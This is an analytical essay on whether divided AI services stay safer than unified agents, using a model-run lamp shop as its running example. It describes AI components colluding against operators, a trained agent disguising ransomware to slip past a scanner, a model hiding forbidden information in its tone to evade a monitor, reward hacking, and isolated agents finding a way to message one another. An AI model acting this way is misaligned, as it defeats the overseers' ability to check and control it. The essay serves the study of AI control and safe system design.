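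A market would pass the test too. If a port closes, traders send goods by other routes, although nobody directs all of them. Someone trying to stop a harmful trade would find this rerouting just as frustrating as if one planner were responsible. So the test may not be too generous, even though few people would call a market an agent.

Customers pay for this ability to recover, so its presence alone is no reason for alarm. The crucial test is whether the model stops when its owner forbids a course of action. The owner wants it to look for another supplier if the current one goes bankrupt. But if the owner forbids further purchases and the model finds a way to buy lamps anyway, it is treating the owner's decision as one more obstacle. A system that works around breakdowns and obeys prohibitions is useful and controllable, but no theorem about consistent preferences distinguishes it from a system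 that works around both.

### Collusion among the parts

Services that agree to trade away their vetoes become one agent. This is collusion if it goes against the operators' wishes. Suppose a planner earns 10 points when the owner approves its plan, and a critic earns 2 for each flaw it reports. If the critic reports the plan's only flaw, the owner rejects the plan, so the planner gets nothing and the critic gets 2. If the critic keeps quiet and the planner can pass on half its points, they get 5 each. Giving two services opposing jobs doesn't prevent a deal unless one side's gain is always the other's loss, or they have no way to arrange a deal.

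Drexler focuses on making it hard for AI systems to collude. A chapter of his 2019 report considers question-answering systems that may have reasons to deceive people. He expects collusion to be easier when the participants are few and similar, interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier when the scheme can succeed even if one participant refuses. He therefore recommends using many systems with different histories and roles, and arranging their work so that a single honest answer is enough to expose a deception. Each system should handle a question without remembering earlier ones, and should receive only the information it needs for the job.

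*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay in Drexler's *AI Prospects* series, adds that designers should limit the channels through which the systems can communicate. Drexler thinks developers would want many of these features anyway, because competing proposals give better answers, varied critics find more mistakes, and a fixed model without memory gives more stable results.

The usual objection is that systems much cleverer than their designers will find a way to cooperate if they all gain by it. They might do this without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do. Drexler replies that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others had different knowledge and opposing roles, and would recognize that joining a deception was risky. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the case for inevitable collusion relies on many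 unstated assumptions.

Drexler again needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion to refute the claim that it is inevitable. But an owner has to know whether a particular arrangement works, and the safest conditions suit an AI that gives advice better than one that manages a business. A model that runs a shop for months needs a memory and has to exchange messages with the same agents repeatedly. Each of these makes the shop more useful but also makes collusion easier. Limits on communication must also hold in practice, and the agent incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that software will always stay within them.

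Tomašev and colleagues list the use of copies of one model as an advantage in coordination, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. The same likeness is a weakness for an owner who wants the parts to check one another. Copies might all notice a flaw and not report it, without having agreed to, because each one responds to it in the same way. They might also all overlook it, which isn't collusion but leaves the owner just as badly informed.

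Suppose a plan has a serious flaw and each of ten critics has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they are copies that always respond alike, the chance is 50%, the same as with one critic. If they respond alike in a tenth of cases and independently in the rest, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 5%. Adding a hundred more such critics would hardly reduce it, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the cases in which they respond alike.

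Copies would share good dispositions as well. If the model is reliably honest, all ten critics will report the flaw. The owner's safety therefore depends on one model's character, much as it would with a single agent. The owner can allow for this by treating any number of copies as a single source and looking for critics from other developers. Even those may be less independent than they seem, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

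## Whether divided systems can match unified ones

Bounded services make the world safer only if people use them. If a unified agent runs the lamp shop better and for less money, most owners will choose the agent instead.

### What division costs

Ngo expects the unified agent to outperform separate services, because many jobs don't split cleanly and the services would need many of the same abilities. In *Comments on CAIS*, he says a general intelligence could well have modules, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it exchanges information with the others.

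In the lamp shop, the forecasting tool sends the pricing tool one number, say 140 desk lamps for December. The owner can read and question that number, but it doesn't show that 40 of last December's lamps went to a school, and the pricing tool can't work that out. A developer could instead train the two tools as one system and let training determine what passes between them. The tools might then exchange a few thousand numbers that lead to a better price but mean nothing to the owner. Ngo expects the jointly trained system to perform better because people aren't clever enough to design the best internal structures.

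*How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes another critic of Drexler who drew the same lesson from computer vision and language processing. The critic expected structured systems to arrive first because they tend to need less computing power, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler accepts that training a whole system at once works well for a particular task, but he doubts that it makes sense for all tasks together. A developer who wanted one undifferentiated system to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research would have to decide what information it receives and how to score it. Drexler sees no reason to expect training the abilities together to work better than training them separately.

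He also argues that "structure arises from composing components, not partitioning unitary systems". Developers build larger systems out of components that already work. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a car trained only on driving might not learn to expect it. A component that had learned about children on playgrounds would supply the missing knowledge.

Language models have weakened this example, because a model trained on a large share of the world's text learns about playgrounds, roads and mathematics together. When Drexler wrote, skill at one video game hardly helped a system play another, so it was natural to think that knowledge of playgrounds would need its own component. His general point about composition holds up better, since developers build products by connecting models to tools and to one another.

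Drexler also allows that distinct components can be deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations. This would recover much of the performance that Ngo thinks is lost by dividing a system. But one reason to keep the forecasting tool and the pricing tool separate was that the owner could read what passes between them, and with deep integration the owner no longer could.

### The arithmetic of long jobs

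Division also creates places to check the work, which partly offsets these disadvantages. This matters most in long jobs. If a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps correctly and about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000.

A unified agent can still complete long tasks, because it can notice its own mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, its effective reliability rises from 99.9% to 99.99% per step, and it completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. But a divided system can have a separate check after every step.

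Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use voting as the check. They put the same small question to a language model again and again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, there is only one wrong answer, and the votes are independent. The right answer then wins with probability

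pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The formula follows from pairing up the ways a vote can go. If a series of votes ends with the right answer *k* ahead, reversing every vote gives a series that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the ratio of the overall chances of a right and a wrong result.

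If the probability *p* that a single vote is right is 0.99, each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 99, which makes a very large difference over 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
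| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Longer jobs therefore need only slightly more voting. With this model, raising the required lead by one vote is enough for a job about 99 times as long.

However, the pieces have to be small. If Meyerson and colleagues had given each call 1,000 steps instead of one, then at 99% accuracy per step, a call would get all 1,000 right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and two calls would hardly ever agree on a correct answer. They calculate that the cost of reaching a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

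Voting also lowers accuracy where the model is usually wrong. If it has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and the required lead is 3 votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would reduce that further.

### A million moves

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Working alone, leading language models of 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

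The researchers gave every move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. They threw away badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words), since answers that long often reflected confused reasoning. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. With a required lead of 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

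At one error per thousand, the formula puts the chance of success with a lead of 3 at about 99.9%, so the result fits the theory. The errors weren't entirely independent, though. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason, and when the researchers counted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected by chance. The method would have failed on a job with a few steps that the model reliably gets wrong.

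The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. One call has to pass only the current position and the last move to the next. Every step has one right answer, which a program can recognize by comparing text, and the steps are about equally hard. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so they tested only execution, which they distinguish from insight, or finding a strategy. They acknowledge that a person could instead write a short program to solve the puzzle.

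Some of the lamp shop's work is similar. Each supplier's invoice contains the prices and quantities needed to check it, and has one correct total. Deciding whether to launch a floor lamp is different because no single small question contains all the information it depends on. Two good answers might also use different words and recommend different prices, so a program couldn't count them as votes for the same thing.

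Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the division of problems. In an early version, some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, another problem that people already know how to break up.

They also expect safety benefits. A model that is given only one move of a puzzle has little opportunity to do harm or to collude with the models handling other moves. Drexler recommends much the same conditions for preventing collusion. An owner could therefore have both high reliability and tight restrictions for work like checking invoices, but it is much less clear that this is possible for running the shop.

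### Teams on an equal budget

Most jobs fall somewhere between the puzzle and the shop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of realistic tasks. The agents in a team either worked separately and had their answers joined by a program, took direction from an orchestrator, debated as equals, or combined an orchestrator with direct discussion. The researchers tested 260 configurations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

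| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over every team and task, the change was −0.3%, but this average hides differences between tasks. A financial question splits well because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent that has to make a wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts it. A team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to look up and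 every agent could already see the inventory. This left the team with less of its budget for making the wall.

This supports Ngo's view of jobs whose steps depend closely on one another, and Drexler's view of jobs made of separable parts. Neither kind of job is rare. Dividing the work can also take many more turns. In the experiment, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a team with an orchestrator averaged 27.7, and a team that combined an orchestrator with direct discussion averaged 44.3.

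Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked on software repair and command-line work. It fits office work poorly, because a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and the best team still did slightly better. The term in their statistical model that produces the 45% figure is also no longer statistically significant when they account for the similarity of results from the same task set. Still, a team clearly has less to add when one agent can already do the job. As models improve, single agents will be able to do more of today's jobs, though people will also give them harder ones.

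They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, not the share of tasks that failed. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

An equal budget is the right way to test whether division itself helps, but this one was small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A company with a valuable job can pay for more, which may give a team enough tokens for its discussions. The team will still reach a limit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents building web applications and found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved.

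Much of the overhead arises because agents have to put their reasoning into words for one another. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might eventually exchange their internal states directly, which would reduce this overhead. This change, too, would help a divided system compete but make it harder to supervise, because it would remove the written messages that Tomašev and colleagues hope to monitor.

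### Why discussion goes wrong

Teams of agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with cost. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular frameworks for building such teams. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers and their expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 records of agents at work, then looked for those failures in a set of 1,642 records.

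Flaws in the system's design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, such as agents ignoring their roles or not knowing when to stop. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for instance when one withheld information that another needed. In the remaining 23.5%, the system checked its work badly or not at all. Two attempts to fix the designs raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%. Better engineering can therefore prevent some failures, but these gains are modest compared with the high failure rates.

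The percentages cover only failures that fit the 14 categories. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63% were of types missing from Cemri and colleagues' list. Many agent systems break down in ways that a study of conversations between agents would miss.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team does as well as its best member. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to people adrift at sea. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind the experts' ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings contained 56% more error than the ranking that agent produced alone. Teams that were told which agent was the expert did no better, with 59% more error.

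The records suggest that teams fell behind their experts because the other agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In a similar exercise set on the Moon, one agent wanted to rank a portable heater higher. The expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature and that the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another agent acknowledged these points and proposed a compromise. Teams whose agents compromised more often did worse on the Moon exercise, and larger teams fell further behind their experts. But compromising also limited the damage when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted that agent's influence too.

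These exercises used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also gave five standard tests to teams of stronger models and reported that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a severe standard, a hypothetical selector that picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this selector would have scored 47.5%, while the team scored 28% and the best single model scored 29%. Teams came within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests and lost by about ten points on the fifth, a mathematics test. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it beat the best single model on four tests, but nobody has that information in ordinary use.

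So these teams performed about as well as their best member, at several times the cost. That is a poor return, but much better than the headline figure suggests.

Discussion also undermines the independence that voting depends on. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that many of the problems appeared after agents first saw one another's answers, when they agreed too early or dropped a correct minority view. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, no voter saw another's vote. An owner who wants several models to check a result should therefore collect their answers before letting them discuss it.

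### Whether the parts stayed narrow

Few of the parts in these experiments were narrow in ability. Meyerson and colleagues used one general model more than a million times. Kim and colleagues compared agents that were general models with different roles, and Pappu and colleagues also built their teams from well-known general models. Ngo predicted that services would merge because they need the same abilities. Developers have done something slightly different, putting the shared abilities into one model and then using many copies of it, each with a narrow assignment.

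Some specialized models have outperformed general ones. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind for biology. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, it had the highest score of any available model on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in another test. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, reported that it also beat GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on LifeSciBench, a test that did not include Anthropic's models.

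A lead on six of eleven tasks is small. GPT-Rosalind is also a broad tool, covering chemistry, genomics and protein engineering and able to use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. heise online describes GPT-5 and its successors as GPT-Rosalind's predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI adapted a general model to biology. Drexler came to expect this kind of specialization in 2023, and it leaves most of the model's general ability in place.

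Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams of mixed models on finding information on the web, and variety among the models did little to make up for weaker ones. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Those that debated as equals gained about two points, mostly because of their stronger member.

Some demanding work should still divide well. A formal proof, which spells out every step so that a program can check it, shares the most helpful features of the Towers of Hanoi. Mathematicians can state each intermediate result exactly, so an agent can use it without knowing how another agent proved it. The program rejects any step that doesn't follow, so errors can't accumulate. But many of the intermediate results are hard to prove, unlike the moves of the puzzle, so the agents that prove them may need broad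 ability even when each has a narrow assignment.

A lamp shop has no program that can check whether its sales figures justify launching a floor lamp. Its owner can still divide the work where the parts are separable, and may get better results that way. But the cheapest competent tool for each part will often be a copy of a general model, so a divided system can now compete with a unified one without being made of weak components. Because each copy could do far more than its assignment requires, the owner has to rely on the limits placed on it.

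## What the orchestrator adds

A general model can write one advertisement and stop, or run the lamp shop until the end of December. Much of the difference comes from the software around the model, which determines how often the model runs, what earlier information it can look up and which tools it can use. An owner who wants to know whether a set of harmless tools has become goal-directed should therefore first examine the orchestrator that connects them.

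### One turn of the loop

Suppose it is 3 December in the model-run shop. The scaffold gives the model its notes, a list of tools and its objective, which is to keep the shop profitable until the end of the month. According to the notes, the shop began the month with 60 desk lamps. The model calls the forecasting tool, which predicts sales of 140 for the month. At that rate the lamps will run out around the 13th, so the model sets a subgoal that nobody gave it, to get 80 more within ten days.

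The model chooses the stock-ordering tool and requests 80 lamps. The tool returns an error because the supplier's ordering interface is down. The scaffold adds the error to the text the model reads, and the model records that the order is still outstanding. It then revises its plan, keeping the same subgoal but looking for another way to reach it.

Each part of this arrangement contributes something different. Without the loop, the model would place one order and get no feedback when it failed. Without memory, it would get that feedback but have no record of it the next day. If it couldn't set subgoals, it could only carry out the owner's instructions as worded. Without permission to act, it would be the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind, reporting that the shop needs 80 lamps and then waiting.

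*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) draws a similar distinction. An agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, and its ability to pursue complex goals depends on its memory and the underlying model. Its tools determine only which actions it can take. Connecting another tool to the lamp shop therefore lets the shop take more kinds of action without making it more persistent.

Persistence can even appear by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel. The lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start because the system cuts off the model's working text beyond 200,000 tokens, according to passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions and searched the web endlessly for sources that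 didn't exist. Anthropic improved this behaviour mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. A loop will keep running if it can't complete its task and has no good rule for giving up, so a hidden aim isn't needed to explain the endless searching.

### The shop under four controllers

The failed order gives a simple way to compare controllers, because the five tools stay the same and only the part that calls them changes.

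A fixed script gets the error at two in the morning. If its programmer allowed for three retries and an email to the owner, it does those and stops. Unless the owner steps in, the shop runs out of desk lamps around the 13th.

A router reads each request and passes it to the tool that fits. When the owner types "order 80 desk lamps", it calls the ordering tool and, if the order fails, returns the error. The router may be a very capable language model that understands requests its programmers didn't foresee. But its job ends with each request, so it doesn't come back to the failed order. If a customer asks the next morning when desk lamps will be available, the router handles that as a separate question.

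A language-model orchestrator finds another way. It might order the 80 lamps from a second supplier at $3 more each and raise the retail price until they arrive. Its prompt gives it an objective, and its general training gives it some idea of how people run shops. If the owner changed the prompt to "sell everything and close by the end of December", the same model would stop looking for more lamps and start discounting the ones in stock.

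The last controller has the same loop and tools, but its developer has trained it on ten thousand simulated months, rewarding each run according to the profit on the final day. In some of those months an ordering interface failed, and the runs that had already opened a second account made more money, so training strengthened that habit even though nobody had mentioned backup suppliers. This orchestrator may have opened the account on 1 December, two days before it needed one.

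Training could strengthen worse habits in the same way. If the shop takes payment in December for lamps it can't deliver and refunds the customers in January, December's profit goes up, and so does the reward. Changing the prompt may also have less effect on this orchestrator, because the habits are now in the model's parameters.

When a route is blocked, the script and the router stop, while both orchestrators keep working towards the same result, which is the behavioural mark of an agent. The router is the most important comparison because it may run on the same model as the orchestrator and have the same tools, so neither intelligence nor access to tools accounts for the difference.

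### A thousand agents and one lead

Anthropic has tried the same components on a far harder task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. All ran on an early version of the same model. One lead agent was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers.

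The team's memory was an ordinary database, in which agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. Anthropic had learned how much shared memory matters while producing its first version of the proof, published in September. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. The platform didn't make them better at mathematics, but it let any agent see what remained to be done and which pieces were ready for work.

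Anthropic reported that people had occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement during that first successful run. In the November experiment, no researcher steered the team, but the scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. So some of the persistence that an observer might credit to the model can come from a timer.

People also supplied many of the subgoals. The team received 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the September proof. The agents still had to work out how to get from one milestone to the next and how to organize a thousand workers. But they also had this help and a newer model, so comparing their time with September's 11 days doesn't show how much the lead added.

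Anthropic was strictest about what the agents were permitted to do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Under these limits, a team can pursue a goal relentlessly but can act on almost nothing outside the project. This is true only if the limits hold. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to message one another.

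Current models seem to need a lead agent, although there are other ways to organize such a team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they call one another like tools, with a clear request and result, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents working for different people shared a budget. A developer who starts with equal agents therefore has a practical reason to put one of them in charge.

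### Ngo's overseer

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo worries about the service in Drexler's model that allocates all the others. He accepts that developers can train many services in ways that make them naturally bounded and short-sighted. A translation service, for example, finishes one text and starts afresh on the next. He doubts that this works for the allocating service.

That service, the overseer, needs broad knowledge to combine the others for unfamiliar jobs, and it has to complete complex plans. Ngo therefore expects its training to involve arbitrarily long episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. A shop's overseer, for example, can't learn whether opening a workshop was a good decision from an episode that ends the same day.

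The danger comes from how useful the services are. Ngo assumes that some combination of them performs well on most complex tasks, since otherwise people would build something else. If so, some combination will probably also serve whatever goal the overseer has. For example, the payment tool will pay an invoice whether or not the purchase serves the owner's plan.

This is a strong argument about what a misaligned overseer could do, but a weaker one that the overseer will be misaligned, and Ngo words it conditionally. Long episodes and broad knowledge give an overseer the means to pursue a goal of its own, but whether it acquires one depends on how developers train it.

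### A small model in charge of larger ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), working mainly at the chipmaker Nvidia, trained a small language model with eight billion parameters to oversee other tools. These included web search, a code interpreter, specialized mathematics models and GPT-5, which was far more capable than the overseer. The small model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result, for up to 50 turns.

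Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam show where the system's ability came from.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.2% |
| With search and a code interpreter | 4.7% |
| With larger models to call as well | 30.6% |
| The same, after training as an orchestrator | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter | 35.1% |

Access to larger models added about 26 points, and training the orchestrator added another 6.5. Training also cut the average cost per question from 27.6 cents to 9.2, because the orchestrator learned when a cheaper tool was good enough. Orchestration is a separate skill, since GPT-5 scored only 21.2% with the same tools and models. GPT-5 tended to pass the work to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini.

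Ngo expected an overseer to need a broad understanding of the world. These results suggest that it can get much of that understanding from the services it directs. That could help with safety, because a small controller may be easier to test and monitor than a large one. But it also means that a modest model with poor judgment can direct abilities well beyond its own.

The training rewarded outcomes, so an attempt that didn't solve its task earned nothing, however sensible its steps. The score for a successful attempt depended on its cost, its speed and the user's preferences among tools. Su and colleagues found that the trained orchestrator followed those preferences better than any of the untrained models they compared, including GPT-5. Training on outcomes therefore needn't make a system harder to direct, if the score includes what the user wants. But the tasks ended after 50 turns at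 most, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer that learns from months of business.

### Dividing the overseer

Ngo guessed that Drexler would respond by building the overseer itself from bounded services. In the lamp shop, a planner could propose a plan for the month and stop. A dispatcher could then receive one day's part of the plan, a fixed sum and only the tools needed for that day's work. A reviewer could compare the results with the plan every week. No component would have both the monthly objective and the power to spend money.

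Suppose the ordering interface fails again. The plan names only one supplier, so the dispatcher reports the failure and stops. The reviewer reads the report at the end of the week and requests a new plan, the planner proposes three, and the owner chooses one the next morning. The undivided orchestrator would have found another supplier within minutes. The owner could let the dispatcher handle more failures itself, but each added permission would restore some of the overseer that the division was supposed to remove.

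Information is also lost between components. If the dispatcher detects that a supplier has become slow to answer, that information reaches the planner only if somebody thought to include it in the report. Longer reports help, but every component then has to process them, which takes time and computing power.

Limiting how long each component runs doesn't shorten the time over which the system can pursue an objective if a document carries that objective from one component to the next. Anthropic's lead agent saved its plan because it would lose the text in which it had formed the plan. In the same way, thirty dispatchers that each run for one day and read the same plan can pursue it as steadily as one that runs for thirty days. Dividing the work among dispatchers does more good when they can't edit the plan and the owner reads it.

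Training can also undo the division. If the developer trains the planner, dispatcher and reviewer together on the month's profit, all three learn to do whatever raises it. The reviewer might learn to overlook a profitable irregularity, even though it is still a separate component. To prevent this, the developer has to separate what the components learn from as well as what they do.

### Learning from the final result

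Outcome-based training rewards a system for its final result. Its attraction is that the developer doesn't have to know how to do the job. The system tries many sequences of actions, and training makes the actions in successful sequences more likely, including early ones that paid off only much later. In the usual formula, training favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

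r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 1, an action that brings no reward today can score well because it leads to rewards next week.

This is how the shop's trained orchestrator learned to open a second supplier account, and how it might learn to exploit the gap between December's payments and January's refunds. Exploiting that gap would be reward hacking, researchers' term for earning a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted.

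Developers usually respond by looking for bad behaviour and penalizing it. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can backfire with a hypothetical agent trained to make a profit using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in further training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognizes it, and continue sending ransomware without triggering the alarms.

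### Approval instead of results

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method removes later rewards from the formula and replaces them with an overseer's judgment, made at the time, of how useful the action will be:

r₀ + A

The approval A can be based on predictions about the far future, but it mustn't depend on what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, as long as they make sense to whoever gives the approval.

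Suppose the desk lamps run out on 13 December and the orchestrator has to label them on the website. If it marks them "out of stock", the checkout blocks orders for them, and some customers buy floor lamps instead, adding $1,000 to December's profit. If it writes "delivery date to be confirmed", customers pay $4,000 in advance for lamps that never arrive, and the refunds go out in January. The label itself brings in no money, so r₀ is 0 in both cases.

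With γ = 1, the vague label earns 0 + 4,000 and the clear label earns 0 + 1,000, so ordinary training favours the vague one. Under MONA, the overseer looks only at the proposed label. It expects the clear label to be worth about $1,000 and gives the vague one 500 because a few customters might wait, so training favours the clear label. This works even if the overseer never discovers the trick with the refunds, as long as it sees no great benefit in being vague.

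Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made bad code look good. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another environment, a model wrote a summary of a loan application that left out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone to decide. The model trained with MONA reached roughly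 the best score possible without using nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

A variation on the loan experiment is directly relevant to Ngo's overseer. The researchers fixed the model that made the final decision, trained only the model that wrote the summaries, and based the approval of each summary on the decision that followed. The summarizing model learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed model responded to the tone, although nobody had trained it to do so. This is a small, real case of a trained component causing an unchanged one to serve a purpose that the system's designers had ruled out. It also shows that MONA stops working when approval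 depends on results.

The third environment was a simple grid on which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published data that an agent given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while an agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. With the best version, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The new agents had at most about 3,000 steps of training, whereas the original experiment used around a million, so much of the shortfall may be due to too little training.

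### What approval costs

MONA can be seen as a way of dividing the overseer by time instead of by job. Each action earns its own reward, so training gives the agent no reason to set something up for its later self to exploit. The approvals happen during training, so the owner doesn't have to approve each action once the system is in use, which avoids most of the delay that Gwern expected to push people out of the loop. The overseer can spend days evaluating a single step, or hire a research team to evaluate it.

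Training with MONA reduces performance. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. A shop trained this way would miss good strategies that its overseer couldn't recognize, and a competitor who trained on profit alone might find them.

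MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. If a single command could take payment for nonexistent lamps, the money would arrive at once as r₀. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. The agent also has an incentive to make an action look better than it is, especially if it may explain itself before the overseer decides. Yudkowsky's worry about advice chosen for its effect on the reader applies here too. Finally, MONA removes only the incentives that this stage of training would create, so a language model might still pursue goals it acquired in earlier training.

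Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025 because they considered those systems too weak to justify the loss in performance. They wrote before the agent incidents of 2026, and developers of orchestrators that run for weeks might now judge that loss differently.

### Tools that can do almost anything

An orchestrator's tools limit what it can do, however developers train it. With only the five original tools, even a badly misaligned model can't do much more than misprice lamps, publish bad advertisements, order too much stock and misuse the shop's money. The owner can set a limit on each of these. If the owner adds a web browser as a sixth tool, the model can also open accounts, hire people and buy things that have nothing to do with lamps. The owner can then no longer predict much about what the system might do from its list of tools.

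Stein's census suggests that people are connecting more tools of this kind. It covers 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Action tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Other tools only read information or help with reasoning. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Packages that could act made up 94% of general-purpose package downloads.

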